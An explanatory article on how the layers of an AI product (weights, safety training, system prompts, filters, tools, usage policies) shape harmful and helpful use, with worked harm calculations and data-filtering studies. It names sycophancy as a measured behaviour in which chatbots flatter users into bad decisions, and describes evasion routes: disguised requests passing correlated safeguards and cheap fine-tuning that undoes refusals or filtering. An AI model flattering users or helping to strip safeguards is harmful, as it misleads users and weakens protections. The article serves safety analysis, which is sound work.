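# Layered AI products: how models, fine-tuning, filters, plugins and usage policies change what AI is used for

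## The parts of an AI product and who controls them

An AI product, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an image generator, is software built around one or more AI models. The model produces the words, code or pictures. The product also includes standing instructions, programs that screen requests and answers, connections to search engines or email, an account system, and written rules on what people may do with it. Any of these parts counts as a layer if it can change what people ask, what the product answers or what the answer leads to. Together the layers shape the product's distribution of uses, meaning how often people make each kind of request and get an answer, whether the request is helpful or harmful, lawful or unlawful.

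### Model and system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes between models and systems. A model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components so that people can use them. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. In everyday speech, people confuse the two when they say that GPT-5 refused a request that a separate program may have stopped before GPT-5 received it.

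A model's weights store what it has learned. They are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network affects the next. Developers set them in stages. Training on a large amount of text or other data produces a base model, which can continue text but has not yet been taught to follow instructions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning is further training, by the developer or someone else, that changes the weights. Safety training is fine-tuning the developer does to teach the model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones. Its effects stay with the weights when they are used outside the product, but the product's filters and instructions do not.

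The line between model and system is less clear than the definitions suggest, because some of a system's components are models too. For example, the filters that the AI company Anthropic places around its Claude models are versions of Claude. One set of weights can also be used in two systems. Anthropic offers a single model as Claude Fable 5.1 and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards around each.

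### One request, start to finish

Suppose the manager of a cleaning firm asks a chatbot to find out which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and to email the list to staff. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The list would help keep the cleaners safe, but it would also help someone who wanted to make the gas.

Four parties have some control over what happens next. The developer trains the model. The deployer, often the same company, offers a product built on the model. The customer, here the cleaning firm, pays for the product and may configure it. The user types the request.

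The deployer's first control is the account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes defences against fraudulent sign-ups, and warnings and bans for accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Accounts can also widen access. Anthropic relaxes some biology safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

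Next the product assembles the text that the model will read. It puts a system prompt before the manager's words, with standing instructions that might set the assistant's tone, its subject matter or its handling of dangerous topics. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call the result a compound prompt. The deployer writes most of it, though some products let customers or users add their own standing instructions. The product may also add passages from a document store. The manager may never see any of this added text.

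A moderation filter then checks the request. This is a separate program, usually a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), that can block or reroute an input or output. A fallback sends a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model instead of refusing it. As a milder measure, Anthropic's product can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply when a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware. If the filter blocks the cleaning manager's request, that is a false positive, a harmless request or answer that a safeguard blocks or reroutes. The deployer decides how strict the filter is, though the developer often supplies the classifier.

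The model receives the request only at this point, and it may still decline because of its safety training. If it goes ahead, it needs current advice and a way to send email, neither of which its weights provide. A tool is an outside function that the model can call, such as search, code execution or email; a plugin is a packaged tool. The model writes a call, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as further input. This can happen many times for one request. The deployer decides which tools the product has, and customers and users can often switch them on or off. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic judged that spammers could exploit it, so it built a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts.

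An output filter checks the draft answer and can catch problems that could not have been spotted in the request, such as a passage that copies a training example too closely. But a check on the final answer can't stop an email that a tool has already sent, so a product that takes actions also needs checks on its tool calls. The interface then displays the answer and may add something to it. During the 2024 US election, for example, Anthropic showed a banner directing people with voting questions to an authoritative source. The user then decides what to do with the answer.

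The deployer may review the exchange later. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. The manager's one question would matter little in such a review, but several hundred questions about gas yields from one account might lead to a warning or a ban. The standard for that decision is the usage policy, the provider's written rules on what people may use its products for. The provider is the company that hosts the model or publishes its weights, usually the developer.

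Control over these parts follows money and access. Ohm (2024), in *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, compared four ways to shape what a model produces:

- Pretraining, which creates the base model, costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and only the wealthiest companies and countries can afford it.
- Fine-tuning costs anything from a few dollars to millions, and is open to anyone with a pretrained model, data and technical skill.
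- Prompting costs next to nothing, and any user can do it.
- Filtering belongs to whoever deploys the model.

Training and fine-tuning change the model's weights, so their effects persist. A prompt affects one set of outputs, and a filter doesn't change the model. The party closest to the harm often can't easily fix it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, warned that some companies serving the public directly, perhaps small businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell.

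### Two ways of dividing the product

Lee and colleagues wrote about copyright, and they divide generative AI by stage and by actor. Their supply chain has eight stages:

1. People make creative works.
2. Someone turns the works into digital data.
3. Someone compiles the data into training datasets.
4. A developer trains a base model on the datasets.
5. The developer or another party may fine-tune the model.
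6. Someone releases the model or deploys it in a service.
7. Users send prompts and the system generates outputs.
8. Developers align the model and system, using ratings of outputs to adjust them.

The order is loose. Companies usually begin alignment before launch, and generated outputs can become training data for the next model.

The scheme is useful because unconnected parties can control different stages. Meta released the weights of its Llama model. LMSYS Org fine-tuned them on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and published the result as Vicuna, which anyone could then fine-tune again. The parties in such a chain have different knowledge and goals. The first developer may train a model not to reproduce protected works, and someone downstream may undo that training. Plugins complicate the chain further, since each one can bring in another company with its own supply chain.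 Lee and colleagues find no single answer to who is acting even at the moment of generation. The user may direct a passive system, the system may serve a passive user, or the two may be partners, depending on the prompt, the design of the product and how its maker sells it.

Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training unit for people who build AI applications, divides the product into four layers where a builder can intervene. At the model layer, the builder picks a model that suits the job or fine-tunes one. A simpler model than GPT-4 may be enough to classify short texts, for example. The safety system layer includes filters that grade prompts and responses at four levels of severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It also detects systematic abuse, for example by bots. The metaprompt and grounding layer covers the system prompt and any trusted documents that the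 product adds to the request. The user experience layer includes measures such as an interface that limits people to certain subjects and documentation that clearly states what the system cannot do.

Microsoft's account is written for readers choosing among finished models, so it leaves out the training data and the developer's safety training. It also has no separate layer for tools or usage policies. Lee and colleagues include the earlier training steps but group the filters, the system prompt and the interface into one stage, deployment. Their account is better for working out who did what. Microsoft's layers are more useful for explaining why two products built on the same model behave differently, because most of the difference arises within what Lee and colleagues treat as a single stage.

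### An app, an API and a download

A developer can offer the same model in a consumer app, through an application programming interface (API), or as open weights. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. If the cleaning firm used an API to build an assistant for its staff, it would become a deployer itself. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter.

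| Part | Consumer app | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Present | Present | Present, but removable |
| Account check | Provider | Provider checks the customer; customer checks its users | Only if the operator adds one |
| System prompt | Provider | Customer | Operator |
| Moderation filters | Provider | Provider; customer can add more | Only if the operator adds them |
| Tools | Provider | Customer, sometimes from the provider's stock | Operator |
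| Later review | Provider | Provider and customer | Only if the operator does it |
| Usage policy | Provider can enforce it | Provider can enforce it | Licence terms at most |

*Who usually supplies each part. The operator is whoever runs the downloaded model.*

A system prompt can make a model measurably less likely to help with harmful requests. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on such requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with its production filters switched off. Through the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of the responses gave no help with the harm, compared with 99.53% with the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's consumer app. Few finished products would run without a system prompt, but API customers start from that setting. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two earlier models had got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates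 to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that such updates do not apply to the API, so a customer who builds a companion app on the API has to write its own instructions for those conversations.

A provider can also let customers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights, which is an option between API access and downloadable weights. Some developers who publish weights restrict how they can be used, and others publish weights, data and code with no use restrictions. The word "release" causes some confusion because Lee and colleagues use it only for weights that others can download, while Bengio and colleagues also use it for access through an API.

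Once a model's weights are out, the developer cannot recall them. Meta at first gave Llama only to people who applied for it, but the weights soon leaked onto the message board 4chan. The next version, Llama 2, came with a list of prohibited uses, which Lee and colleagues considered impossible to enforce. This slightly overstates the problem. The developer has no technical control, since it sees none of the traffic and has no account to close, but it can still sue a licensee it can identify. Hosting sites can also take down copies that someone has modified for harmful purposes, as Bengio and colleagues point out, though neither remedy reaches a copy on a private machine.

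### Harmful, unlawful, forbidden, refused

A request to an AI product can be harmful, unlawful, against the provider's policy, or refused by the model, and arguments about AI safety often treat these four descriptions as the same. Whether a use is harmful depends on its consequences, and whether it is unlawful depends on the legislature and courts of a particular place. The provider decides what its policy forbids, while a refusal is an event in which the model declines a request. The four overlap heavily, and a request for help with a phishing email will usually fit all of them, but some requests fit only some.

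Some uses of AI are harmful even though they break no law or rule. Bengio and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter or validate their users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. For example, a man might ask a chatbot for its opinion of his plan to put his savings into a hopeless business, and lose the money after the chatbot praises the plan.

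Uses that are unlawful but neither harmful nor against a usage policy are harder to find. If a product's policy tells customers to obey the law, every unlawful use also breaches the policy, so that product has no such uses. They can occur where no policy exists. For example, someone could use a fully open model, published with no use restrictions, to reproduce a forgotten poem that is still in copyright but whose owner nobody can trace. Posting the poem online would infringe copyright unless a defence such as fair use applied, but it is hard to say whom it would hurt.

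Some uses of an AI product are forbidden only by the provider's commercial terms. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted Anthropic's statement that using Claude to develop competing models violates its terms of service. A student who uses Claude to debug a small rival chatbot breaks that term and may be in breach of contract, but no statute prohibits writing such code and nobody is seriously worse off. The project's size matters because Anthropic said in the same passage that it had also limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development.

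Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but that the company considers appropriate to answer. The model refused 0.34% of them on claude.ai and none through the API with no system prompt. The weights were the same in both tests, so even a refusal by the model can depend on instructions the deployer wrote.

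## How to measure a change in the distribution of uses

Refusal rates such as those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from a fixed list of test prompts. They are no guide to how often people send such prompts, whether a filter stops the answer, or what anyone does with an answer that gets through. The harm a product leads to depends on all of these. One way to keep them apart is to write expected harm as a sum:

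H = Σ q(r) · m(a|r) · f(r,a) · h(r,a)

The sum runs over every request r and every answer a that the model could give to it. q(r) is the number of times people make the request in a given period, such as a month. m(a|r) is the probability that the model gives answer a, f(r,a) is the probability that this answer passes the filters, and h(r,a) is the average harm it leads to if it passes. The expected benefit, B, is the same sum with the average benefit b(r,a) in place of h(r,a).

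Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 people ask the cleaning manager's question about poisonous gas in a month. The model gives a full list three times out of four, and the filter passes four-fifths of those lists, so 1,200 reach users. If one reader in 100 avoids an accident thanks to the list and one in 100,000 uses it to hurt somebody, the lists lead to an average of 12 avoided accidents and 0.012 attacks. If a stricter filter passes only two-fifths of the lists, both numbers halve. For a dual-use request, a filter that treats every asker alike can't reduce the harm without reducing the benefit in the same proportion. To improve the balance, the product has to distinguish between askers or change the answer, for example by leaving out quantities that only an attacker would need.

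H and B are also in different units, and the formula doesn't specify how many avoided accidents outweigh one attack. Averages estimated from samples can also miss rare, severe harms. If one request in a billion helped someone start an epidemic, it could outweigh every phishing email in H, but a sample of a million conversations would probably not contain it.

### Which layer changes which factor

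Usage policies and account checks mainly change q, because they affect who can ask and what people bother to try. Training, fine-tuning and the system prompt change m, and moderation filters change f. Tools change h, because an assistant that can send an email can do damage that one limited to drafting can't. Tools also enlarge the set of possible answers.

A refusal counts as an answer, with its own harm and benefit. A curt refusal to someone who is thinking about suicide may do harm. A blocked answer adds nothing to the sum. If the product falls back to a weaker model after a block, the sum needs a second term, equal to the chance of a block, 1 − f, times the harm from the weaker model's answer.

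The layers match the factors only roughly, because people respond to what a product can do. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that the share of messages about making, analysing or finding images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7% in the year to July 2025. The share jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image generation, and stayed high after the initial surge. OpenAI had expanded the set of possible answers, and q changed as well. After another image release in April 2026, the share reached 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

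The product also affects how much of a job people hand over. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with its chat product and Cowork, its agent for other kinds of work. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. They more often run on the strongest models, which could explain part of the gap, but among sessions using the mid-sized Sonnet model the gap was still 0.26. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Some of this gap may come from differences in who chooses to use Claude Code.

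### Two safeguards and a million requests

Suppose people send a product 1,000,000 requests in a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and answers the other 100. A filter on the output catches 90% of those answers, so 10 reach users. In this calculation, the two safeguards together stop 99% of the harmful requests.

If the model refuses no harmless request, the same filter also checks 999,000 harmless answers. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it blocks 9,990 of them. Together with the 90 correct blocks, that makes 10,080 blocks, of which under 1% are correct. This share is low because the base rate, the share of harmful items among everything the filter checks, is only about one in 10,000, so a small error rate on the harmless answers produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly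 block only 90 harmless answers, or one in 11,100.

The share of the filter's blocks that are correct depends on the order of the safeguards. If the filter came before the model, it would receive all 1,000 harmful requests and catch 900, and about 8% of its blocks would be correct. The number of harmful answers that got through would still be 10. A filter can therefore score poorly on this measure partly because the model before it already stops most of the harmful requests.

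The figure of 10 comes from multiplying two 10% failure rates to get 1%. That is right only if the failures are independent, meaning the filter does as well on the harmful answers the model let through as on harmful requests in general. Often there is no reason to expect that. Suppose 800 of the harmful requests are blunt and 200 are disguised, perhaps as fiction or by being written in an uncommon language. The model and the filter each stop every blunt request and half of the disguised ones, so each stops 90% of the 1,000 requests when tested separately. But when they are used together, the model answers 100 of the disguised requests and the filter blocks only 50 of those answers. The other 50 get through, five times as many as the multiplication predicts. The filter still blocks 9,990 harmless answers, so the share of its blocks that are correct falls to about 0.5%.

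The two safeguards in this example fail together because the same requests are hard for both, even though neither safeguard influences the other. In general, if each misses a share p of harmful requests and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 10%, that share is 1% when ρ is zero, 5% when ρ is about 0.44, and 10% when ρ is 1, in which case the second safeguard adds nothing.

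Very different products can therefore have two safeguards that each score 90% when tested separately. A more useful test is to run the filter on harmful answers that the model actually gave. If the filter is a version of the same model, as it is at Anthropic, the two could share blind spots, though this needs to be measured. Attackers also reuse whatever wording gets through, which raises q for the requests that both safeguards miss.

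### What people ask chatbots for

The example assumed that one request in 1,000 was harmful. The real figure is much harder to measure than what people use chatbots for in general. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories without any researcher reading them. To check the labels, they compared the model's judgments with people's on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

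By July 2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and writing and seeking information about 24% each. Over the whole period, 10.2% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, 4.2% concerned computer programming, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. The study is good evidence about q by topic but almost none about h, because none of its 24 categories is for harmful or unlawful requests. A question about mixing cleaning products would be classified as how-to advice or specific information whether the cleaning manager or a poisoner asked it.

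It also left out people who would matter a great deal for H. The sample excluded banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, and business plans. Most of these exclusions had sensible privacy reasons. But someone who uses ChatGPT for fraud is more likely than other users to be banned, so the sample probably underrepresents such requests.

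The share and the number of uses of a given type can move in opposite directions. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages fell from 47% of all messages in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, while their number rose from 213 million a day to 716 million. Similarly, a safeguard could reduce the harmful share of a product's uses in a year when the number of harmful answers grew.

OpenAI now updates these statistics regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, and by then ChatGPT had more than a billion users. The dataset omits business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

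As an outside check, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, in a study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*. The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country. An algorithm that grouped the conversations without preset categories found uses that OpenAI's categories hide. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%, and questions about religion stood out in Nigeria and Pakistan.

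The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose to roughly a fifth or more in every country. OpenAI's figure for expressive messages was 11%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified whole conversations and used a narrower definition. Their participants came from a website for paid online micro-work, and two-thirds were men. All were willing to share their ChatGPT history, which someone who had used it to plan a fraud would have had little reason to do.

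The mix of uses differs a lot between products. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that coding was the most common use, at 35%, in a sample of a million Claude conversations from February 2026. Anthropic found romantic and sexual role play in less than 0.1% of another sample, but the share would probably be much higher in an app built for role play. The rate of harmful requests in one product is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in another, even if both run on the same model.

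Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes close to measuring q and m together for Claude. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate (m) was highest for spirituality, at 38%, compared with 25% for relationships. But relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anthropic chose to work on relationship advice first because q times m was largest there. The study doesn't measure h, since a transcript rarely shows whether anyone left a partner on bad advice.

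### Outside researchers and company data

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the products. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real AI conversations.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups ask their own questions about its usage data. Teams at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations on claude.ai, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about 250,000 Claude Code sessions. The researchers never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and software grouped the answers into clusters. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that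 affect others or are hard to undo. If that is right, h and b may both be large for many ordinary requests.

The clusters can't supply the missing rate of harmful use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using them for strong claims about how common different harms are. Claude is instructed to favour naming harms clearly, so it flags some harmless conversations. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will report one every time, however trivial. Anthropic also redacted descriptions of how users got round its safeguards. Across the three studies, it redacted or removed clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. This share isn't a misuse rate, since the review also covered privacy and quality, but it is many times the one in 1,000 in the worked example. Bengio and colleagues found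 the same gap in the literature on AI-generated content in crimes such as fraud and blackmail, where many cases are documented but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI has published rates for a few sensitive kinds of conversation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society pointed out that this came to about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The rate per message was lower, at 0.05%, even though it also included implicit signs.

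False positives can badly distort such estimates because the conversations are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, or 500 messages in a million, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of all other messages. It will find 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A company that counted the flags would report a rate of 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. OpenAI makes the same point about medical tests. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more of the real cases, but it gives no error rates for its detector, so readers can't correct the published figures.

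How much a false positive matters depends on what the product does next. An unnecessary helpline number briefly irritates a user, but blocking the answer deprives a nurse asking about overdoses of useful information.

### Comparing before and after

OpenAI published the rates along with the results of an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It tested the model before and after the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and estimated the change in real use. A failure here is a response that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own standard.

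| Area | Weekly users affected | Messages affected | Failures on hard tests, before and after | Estimated fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% to 9% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% to 8% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 3% | about 80% |

*Rates and results from OpenAI, October 2025. Some users and messages fall into more than one area.*

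For suicide and self-harm, the tests and real use agree fairly well: failures on the tests fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. For psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the tests but only 65% in real use. For emotional reliance, they fell by 94% on the tests and 80% in real use. OpenAI had picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong. Such a test set replaces the real q with one the tester chose, so its results needn't carry over to a product's ordinary traffic.

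In real use, q changes even when the developer changes nothing. In Anthropic's June report, personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Users also change with experience. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who had signed up six months earlier were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If a company launched a new filter on a Friday and compared that weekend with the days before, it would mostly measure the usual difference between weekday and weekend use.

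The best remedy is to assign accounts at random to the old and new versions during the same weeks. Both groups then face the same weekends and tax deadlines, so any lasting difference comes from the change. This works for a single layer, but it's harder to learn which part of a new model made the difference, because developers alter many things at once. Anthropic trained newer models on difficult relationship conversations and then measured half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from its predecessor, but it declined to attribute the drop to the new training data.

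Agents raise the more basic question of what to count as a request. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. One instruction can set off hundreds of actions, and a harmful action may be a method Claude chose itself. For such products it makes more sense to let *a* stand for the whole chain of actions, although the number of possible answers then becomes enormous.

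### Users who go elsewhere

The sum H covers only one product, so it misses what people do when they move to another. In the earlier example of a million requests with independent safeguards, 10 harmful answers get through. If the provider bans the accounts behind half of the harmful requests, or 500 requests, its own count falls to 5. But if a tenth of those 500 requests go to a downloaded model that refuses nothing, that model gives 50 harmful answers, and the total across both products is 55.

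The ban lowers the total only if less than 1% of the lost requests end up at the unrestricted model. This threshold is the share of harmful requests that got past the safeguards before the ban. If 5% had got through, as in the example with disguised requests, the threshold would be 5%. So the better a product already stops harmful requests, the less migration it takes to cancel the gain from a ban. This calculation counts answers rather than harm. A downloaded model may be weaker and give answers with a lower h, and many people won't take the trouble to set one up.

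When people move between products, it can easily look like a change in what they want. Requests for technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. Anthropic reports a similar shift of coding tasks from claude.ai to more automated products. These people probably wanted better tools, so their moves are weak evidence of what happens after a refusal or a ban.

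When the research company dscout asked participants how they would have done the same task without AI, the most common answer was a search engine. For learning, major decisions and shopping, the figure was over 70%. So h and b should count only what an answer adds to what the person would have found anyway. If a bottle of bleach already carries a warning, a chatbot that repeats it adds little to h or b.

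Researchers can't tell from transcripts how much an answer adds. In the personal guidance study, 22% of people mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or digital sources, but Anthropic could not tell whom the others would have asked without Claude. Anthropic proposes interviewing people afterwards. That may work for someone who wanted job advice, but someone who was refused a phishing email has good reason not to answer.

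## The base model: what it makes possible and what it cannot know

If a model cannot produce an answer, that answer does no harm in any product built on the model. Its probability m(a|r) in the sum for H is zero for every request, so no later layer has to stop it. Pretraining strongly affects which answers a model cannot produce, but it happens before anyone types a request, so it can't depend on who is asking or why.

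### What pretraining puts into the weights

During pretraining, a developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model picks up some chemistry, some Python and the wording of some famous speeches because they all help with prediction, without the developer choosing each ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving models capabilities almost indiscriminately, and later training as mostly drawing them out in a form people can use. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

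This description fits factual knowledge better than long practical tasks. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as working code. It is often unclear how much of the final model's skill was already in the base model.

A base model that receives the cleaning manager's question about poisonous gas will continue the text. It might give a correct list, add three more questions as if the page were a quiz, or imitate a forum reply that tells the manager to ask a chemist. It could also produce a refusal, if the page would probably continue that way. People can steer a base model by showing it the pattern they want. In one test for *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) put 16 questions with their answers before the one they wanted the model to answer.

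Pretraining also leaves some texts in the weights nearly word for word, especially texts that appear many times in the training data. Developers can reduce this by deleting duplicates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a language model, removed duplicate and near-duplicate passages for this reason. They also removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and they plan to add filters for individual harms. It is for the courts to decide whether reproducing a memorised passage infringes copyright.

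### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing a dangerous subject from the training data can prevent a model from learning it. They chose knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it by proxy, using facts about dual-use biology that are fairly harmless in themselves. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

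The filter had two stages. First, a program looked for documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents it searched had fewer than two of these terms and passed. A small classifier then checked the rest and passed those it classified as harmless. Running this classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

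In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, or 8.42% of those in the main phase of training. Using the blocklist alone was imprecise. In the last phase, which used better and more specialised text, it flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier marked only 4.96% for removal. Judged by the classifier's results, nearly half of the flagged documents were false positives.

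It was hard to check whether the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, because a model can beat chance on the standard test without it. Each question has four options, and always picking the longest scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

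The result matters most for open weights, where anyone can remove a filter or fine-tune away a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the subject removed from the training data. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by later training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

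In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the protection from data filtering costs under $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, but O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the real obstacle. The research datasets and tests they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

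Filtering the training data also does not block information that reaches the model later. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. A product with a search tool could therefore supply much of the information that the filter removed. The added danger may be small, since a person who can find the right page can also read it without the model.

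A provider could use the same effect deliberately by keeping dual-use material in a database that the model can consult only for vetted users. Without that database, a model that never learned which cleaning products react dangerously is of little use to either the cleaning manager or a poisoner.

Filtering training data seems to affect what a model knows much more than how it tends to behave. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or obliging without any special knowledge. Their guess fits the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

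### Making the ignorance last

Rathi and Radford tried a finer filter, which removes individual words and phrases but keeps the rest of each document. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They measured the loss by how much computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered one does. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing the filtered model had used. When they removed whole documents instead, the ordinary model needed about 1/30.

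Filtering lowered biology scores slightly and didn't noticeably change scores in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the word-level model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed learned this poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

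Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, and after every 50 normal training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

| Method | Added loss on general text | Added loss on biology questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
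|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing words and phrases | 0.06 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing documents, with suppression | 0.01 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

*Results from Glarou and Jaggi for models with about 1 billion parameters, compared with an unfiltered model. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge after pretraining.*

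Suppression made an attack take about 20 times longer than filtering alone did, and it did less damage to the model's biology knowledge than two of the other methods. But an attacker with the right texts could still overcome it by training the model on 2.09 million tokens, which is roughly the length of 15 to 20 novels and only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The results also depend a good deal on the set-up. Undoing the word-level filter took nearly nine times as much text as undoing the document filter in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's.

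Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words, and removed viral proteins from the training data. The models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly changed on others, and the damage was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for about $80 at most. This recovery took a larger fraction of the original training in larger models, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite. None of the models in these four studies had more than 6.9 billion parameters, so it would be rash to assume that any of these findings hold for the larger models behind today's leading products.

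### Ability with the safeguards off

Biology and medicine are fairly self-contained subjects, but breaking into a computer network draws on programming and system administration, which are among the main things people pay AI companies for. Filtering material on those subjects out of the training data would ruin the product, so developers have to rely mostly on the other layers to prevent this kind of misuse.

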